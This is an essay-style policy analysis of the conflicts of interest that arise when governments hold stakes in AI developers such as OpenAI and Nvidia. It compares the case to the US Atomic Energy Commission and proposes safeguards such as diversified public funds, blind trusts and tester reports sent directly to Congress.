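Officials have discussed taking shares in frontier developers but have announced no deal. The idea of a stake in OpenAI came from the company itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it in 2025, according to a CNBC source cited in Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. In June 2026 Trump said that the American public could essentially become "a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% public stake that week, and that Trump said their economic views were not so far apart on some things.

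The best-known version is a proposed 5% government stake in OpenAI. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described "early conversations" about it in July. Other leading American AI companies would give similar stakes to a public fund, but it was unclear whether they supported the idea. A deal might also need an act of Congress.

The talks became public in the same week that Trump signed his order on testing models before release. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. There is no evidence that the proposed gift influenced either decision. But OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with an administration that was also deciding how widely the company could release its next product.

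In an interview reported on 1 October, Time magazine asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he rejected nationalising the leading developers and said he made such deals for the country, not for himself.

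Trump also told Time that he didn't need to wreck an industry from which "we" earn a lot of money, according to 24tv.ua's *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*. By "we" he may have meant the American economy as a whole. If so, he was expressing the mild financial interest that every government has in its industries. Owning a stake in this one would make that interest much stronger.

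In late November Trump said that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". On 1 December the news website Semafor reported that White House officials said people should take his remarks seriously. Trump had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia, and it was unclear how a deal would work, since the company has received no grants like Intel's that the government could convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

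The idea of a federal stake in Nvidia has critics inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Trump himself worried that a purchase could lead to claims of insider trading. His concern was reasonable because the government knows before investors do whether it will let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

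### The president's own Nvidia shares

Trump already has a private interest in Nvidia. At the end of 2025 his accounts held between $13m and $58m of its shares, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock*. The range is wide because US disclosure forms use bands of value instead of exact sums. The holding was worth up to $62m by the end of August 2026, compared with at most $1.3m at the end of 2024, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised in Antena 3's *Trump ar fi deținut acțiuni Nvidia*.

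The holding attracted attention when Trump intervened in the company's affairs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his private life raised national security questions. Trump said he had persuaded the board to take Huang back. Huang returned on 23 November, and the shares rose by more than 30% that day. CBS News estimates that Trump's holding gained between $1.3m and $14.8m.

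The White House says that outside financial institutions manage Trump's investments, and that neither he nor his family can influence what they buy or when. Its spokesman added that computer models run the accounts and copy recognised indexes such as the Schwab 1000, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). Many other investors also own Nvidia through investments that copy indexes, because it is one of the world's most valuable companies. Trump's Nvidia shares are a small part of a fortune that Forbes estimates at more than $6bn.

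This reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that Trump picks shares using inside knowledge, but it does not address the concern that he gains when his decisions help Nvidia. His disclosures are public, so he can know he owns the shares even if a computer chose them.

There is no proof that the shares influenced him. Trump has said he wanted to protect America's lead over China in AI, and he also treats the stock market as a measure of his success. A former official told the Washington Post that Trump had asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, three times to restrict exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips, a step unlikely to help the company's share price. Ethics experts said they had seen no evidence that anyone broke the conflict-of-interest laws.

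Those laws bar most executive branch officials, including Lutnick, from decisions that affect their own finances, but they exempt the president, the vice president and members of Congress. Several of Trump's appointees have sold their Nvidia shares, including Erin Browne, who sold hers before the Senate confirmed her as a Treasury under secretary. Trump has the most power over Nvidia's exports, but he has no legal duty to sell any Nvidia shares he holds.

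Selling the shares would not remove every connection. The New Republic's *Entire Trump Family's Web of Ties to Nvidia Exposed*, citing the New York Times, describes a planned Nvidia deal with Hut 8, a company with ties to the president's son Eric. The magazine is strongly critical of Trump, but a relative's business can create a conflict of interest regardless of who reports it.

### Britain's milder conflict

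The British government has an interest in AI developers' success because the department that houses AISI is also responsible for attracting AI investment and getting public services to use the technology. The government has announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The same ministers are often responsible for both the state's financial interests in AI and decisions about its safety. In February 2025 the department announced its partnership with Anthropic on the day it renamed AISI. That July Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered the use of its models in public services, investment in data centres and the sharing of technical information with AISI. A finding that embarrassed OpenAI could therefore also embarrass the minister who signed the memorandum.

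Imagine that a developer plans to announce a £2bn data centre in the north of England on a Thursday. On the Monday before, AISI finishes a report which finds that the developer's newest model helps criminals write attack software. The developer asks for nothing, but an official suggests publishing the report after the launch, when "people will have time to read it". The official gains no money and may sincerely believe the delay is harmless, but customers spend another week using a model that the government knows has faults.

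This conflict is weaker than the one created by owning shares, because the department receives no income when the developer's value rises. Keeping both jobs in one department also has advantages. Staff who promote AI can learn about its dangers from their colleagues, and a developer may share more with a government that is also a customer. AISI has published serious findings about several companies, so the arrangement has not silenced it. But its freedom to publish should not depend on a minister's courage.

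### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already tried having one agency both promote and regulate a dangerous new technology. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to help companies build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe. The commission employed capable scientists who took accidents seriously, but strict safety requirements would raise costs for the industry the commission was supposed to get started.

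The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its handling of bad news shows the problem with combining those roles. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965, scientists updated the study for larger reactors and found that the toll could reach about 45,000. Neither figure reflected how likely such an accident was, and the commission feared that the public would misunderstand the higher figure. It did not publish the update and released the papers only in 1973.

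Another dispute concerned the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. In tests on a small model in Idaho around 1970, most of the water escaped before it could cool the core. The model differed from a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that the full-size systems would fail. But at public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission's own laboratories said they were less confident in the systems than the commission was. People who had heard the commission promote nuclear power for years had little reason to trust its judgement on the matter.

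Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in a 1974 law. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over development. The law also gave the regulator its own research office, so it did not have to rely on the promoters of nuclear power for evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three may come from the same party.

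Separation did not change attitudes immediately. Many of the regulator's staff had worked for the old commission. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced how the regulator worked. This resembles Kwak's cultural capture, except that the outlook came from the regulator's own predecessor.

Critics have since complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unlike its predecessor, is too cautious. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity may demand more safety than is worth paying for. In 2024 Congress told the commission to change its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. An AI regulator could become too cautious in the same way, but an elected legislature can correct that in public, as Congress did. The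 old Atomic Energy Commission's mistakes were harder to correct because it withheld some of the evidence.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse to license a reactor, whereas neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a model's release. That makes their findings more important, since their only influence comes from publishing or passing on what they learn.

### The case for public stakes

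Supporters of public shareholdings want everyone to benefit if AI makes a few companies extremely rich. Governments normally share such gains through tax, but most of their revenue comes from people's work and spending. If AI replaced many workers, income tax revenue could fall just as more people needed help. A public stake would gain value in that situation, so it would act as a kind of insurance.

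The sums could be large if all the main companies took part. Steven Hill and John Menke estimate that a 5% stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800bn. A government that sold a tenth of the shares each year, while their price rose by 10% a year, would receive about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Hill and Menke argue in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that this is still too little, and that the fund should be permanent, like Norway's.

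A permanent fund would pay less each year. If it spent 4% of $800bn annually, it could give each American about $94:

4% × $800bn ÷ 340 million ≈ $94

A fund that held only the $42.6bn stake in OpenAI could pay about $5. Income from stakes of this size would not replace anyone's wages, though the stakes might grow much faster than the rest of the economy.

A company can also share its gains without making the state a shareholder. In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a fund for public benefit that would start with 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $75bn to $100bn at the valuations under discussion for its stock market listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge*. The fund would give officials no new reason to protect the share price. But Anthropic would own it, so voters would have no say in how the money was spent, and any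 charity that depended on the fund would want Anthropic to do well.

The other argument for public stakes is that shareholders can influence decisions. A 5% holding rarely settles a vote, but governments can negotiate special rights. The US government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some decisions. A similar share in a developer might let the state block the release of a dangerous model.

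A law would usually be a better way to influence developers' safety decisions than a golden share, which lets the state veto certain company decisions. The law would apply to every developer, including those that had given the state no shares, and a court could review how officials used it. Officials can use a golden share in a private meeting, and they might do so to save jobs in a politically important region as readily as to prevent an accident. Using shares to influence a developer also conflicts with the most common safeguard, making the public shareholder passive.

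### Testing the safeguards

The government's Intel holding is already passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. This limits the government's power over the company but not its interest in the share price, which is public. Denying the government votes has the same weakness. By Trump's account, he changed Nvidia's leadership when the government owned no shares in the company.

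A stronger safeguard is to put the shares in a fund whose managers take no instructions from ministers. Ministers could then no longer sell shares before announcing bad news or buy more to reward a friendly company. But they would still know that the state would lose $4.3bn in the OpenAI example.

The most effective change would be for the fund to sell its AI shares gradually and buy a little of everything. Suppose it swapped its $42.6bn stake for a broad portfolio in which OpenAI made up 1%. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would then cost:

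10% × 1% × $42.6bn = $42.6m

Owning 5% of every leading developer would still give the state a financial reason to resist safety rules, because a rule that cut all their values by a tenth would cost an $800bn fund $80bn. If the fund instead invested in many companies and held only 1% of its money in AI developers, the same rule would cost it $800m, assuming its other investments kept their value. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which Altman and his colleagues have suggested as a model, works in much this way, investing the state's oil wealth in many companies. The public would, however, give up part of the gain if AI companies outgrew everyone else.

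A blind trust can help with officials' own holdings if an independent trustee sells the original shares and buys others without telling the owner. Until the trustee sells, the trust isn't blind, because the official knows what it holds. Trump's children run the trust that holds his investments, according to the administration, so it lacks the independent trustee that US rules require for a qualified blind trust. Broad funds are simpler, and US ethics rules already let most officials keep them.

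Selling shares is more important for a president than for a tester, because a tester who used to work for Anthropic can leave a decision to a colleague, but a president can't easily hand over decisions about national security. Richard Painter, a former chief White House ethics lawyer, wants Congress to extend the conflict-of-interest law to the president, the vice president and its own members. Some lawyers might question whether Congress can restrict a president's powers this way. A rule that only made presidents sell individual shares would raise fewer doubts, since it wouldn't limit those powers.

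Disclosure would be far more useful if officials reported exact sums within a few days instead of the ranges they report now, though it wouldn't remove their financial interest. When the government holds a stake in a company, it should also publish the contract and any promise it made to the company. Intel's shareholders had to sue before the public learned what the Commerce Department's lawyer had reportedly said.

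The last safeguard is a tester that reports to the legislature as well as to ministers. The US Government Accountability Office already works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term. It can criticise a department without that department's permission. CAISI could send Congress its full results on the same day it sends them to the commerce secretary. An official who wanted to protect the value of a public stake could then argue against acting on a result but could not hide it from Congress.

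Congress would still have a financial interest in AI companies, because it decides how to spend the income from public stakes and its members may own AI shares. But it also includes opposition members, who usually have something to gain from exposing a finding that the government would like to ignore. If Congress authorises a stake in OpenAI, the same act could bar the Commerce Department from holding the shares and set a deadline for the fund to sell them.
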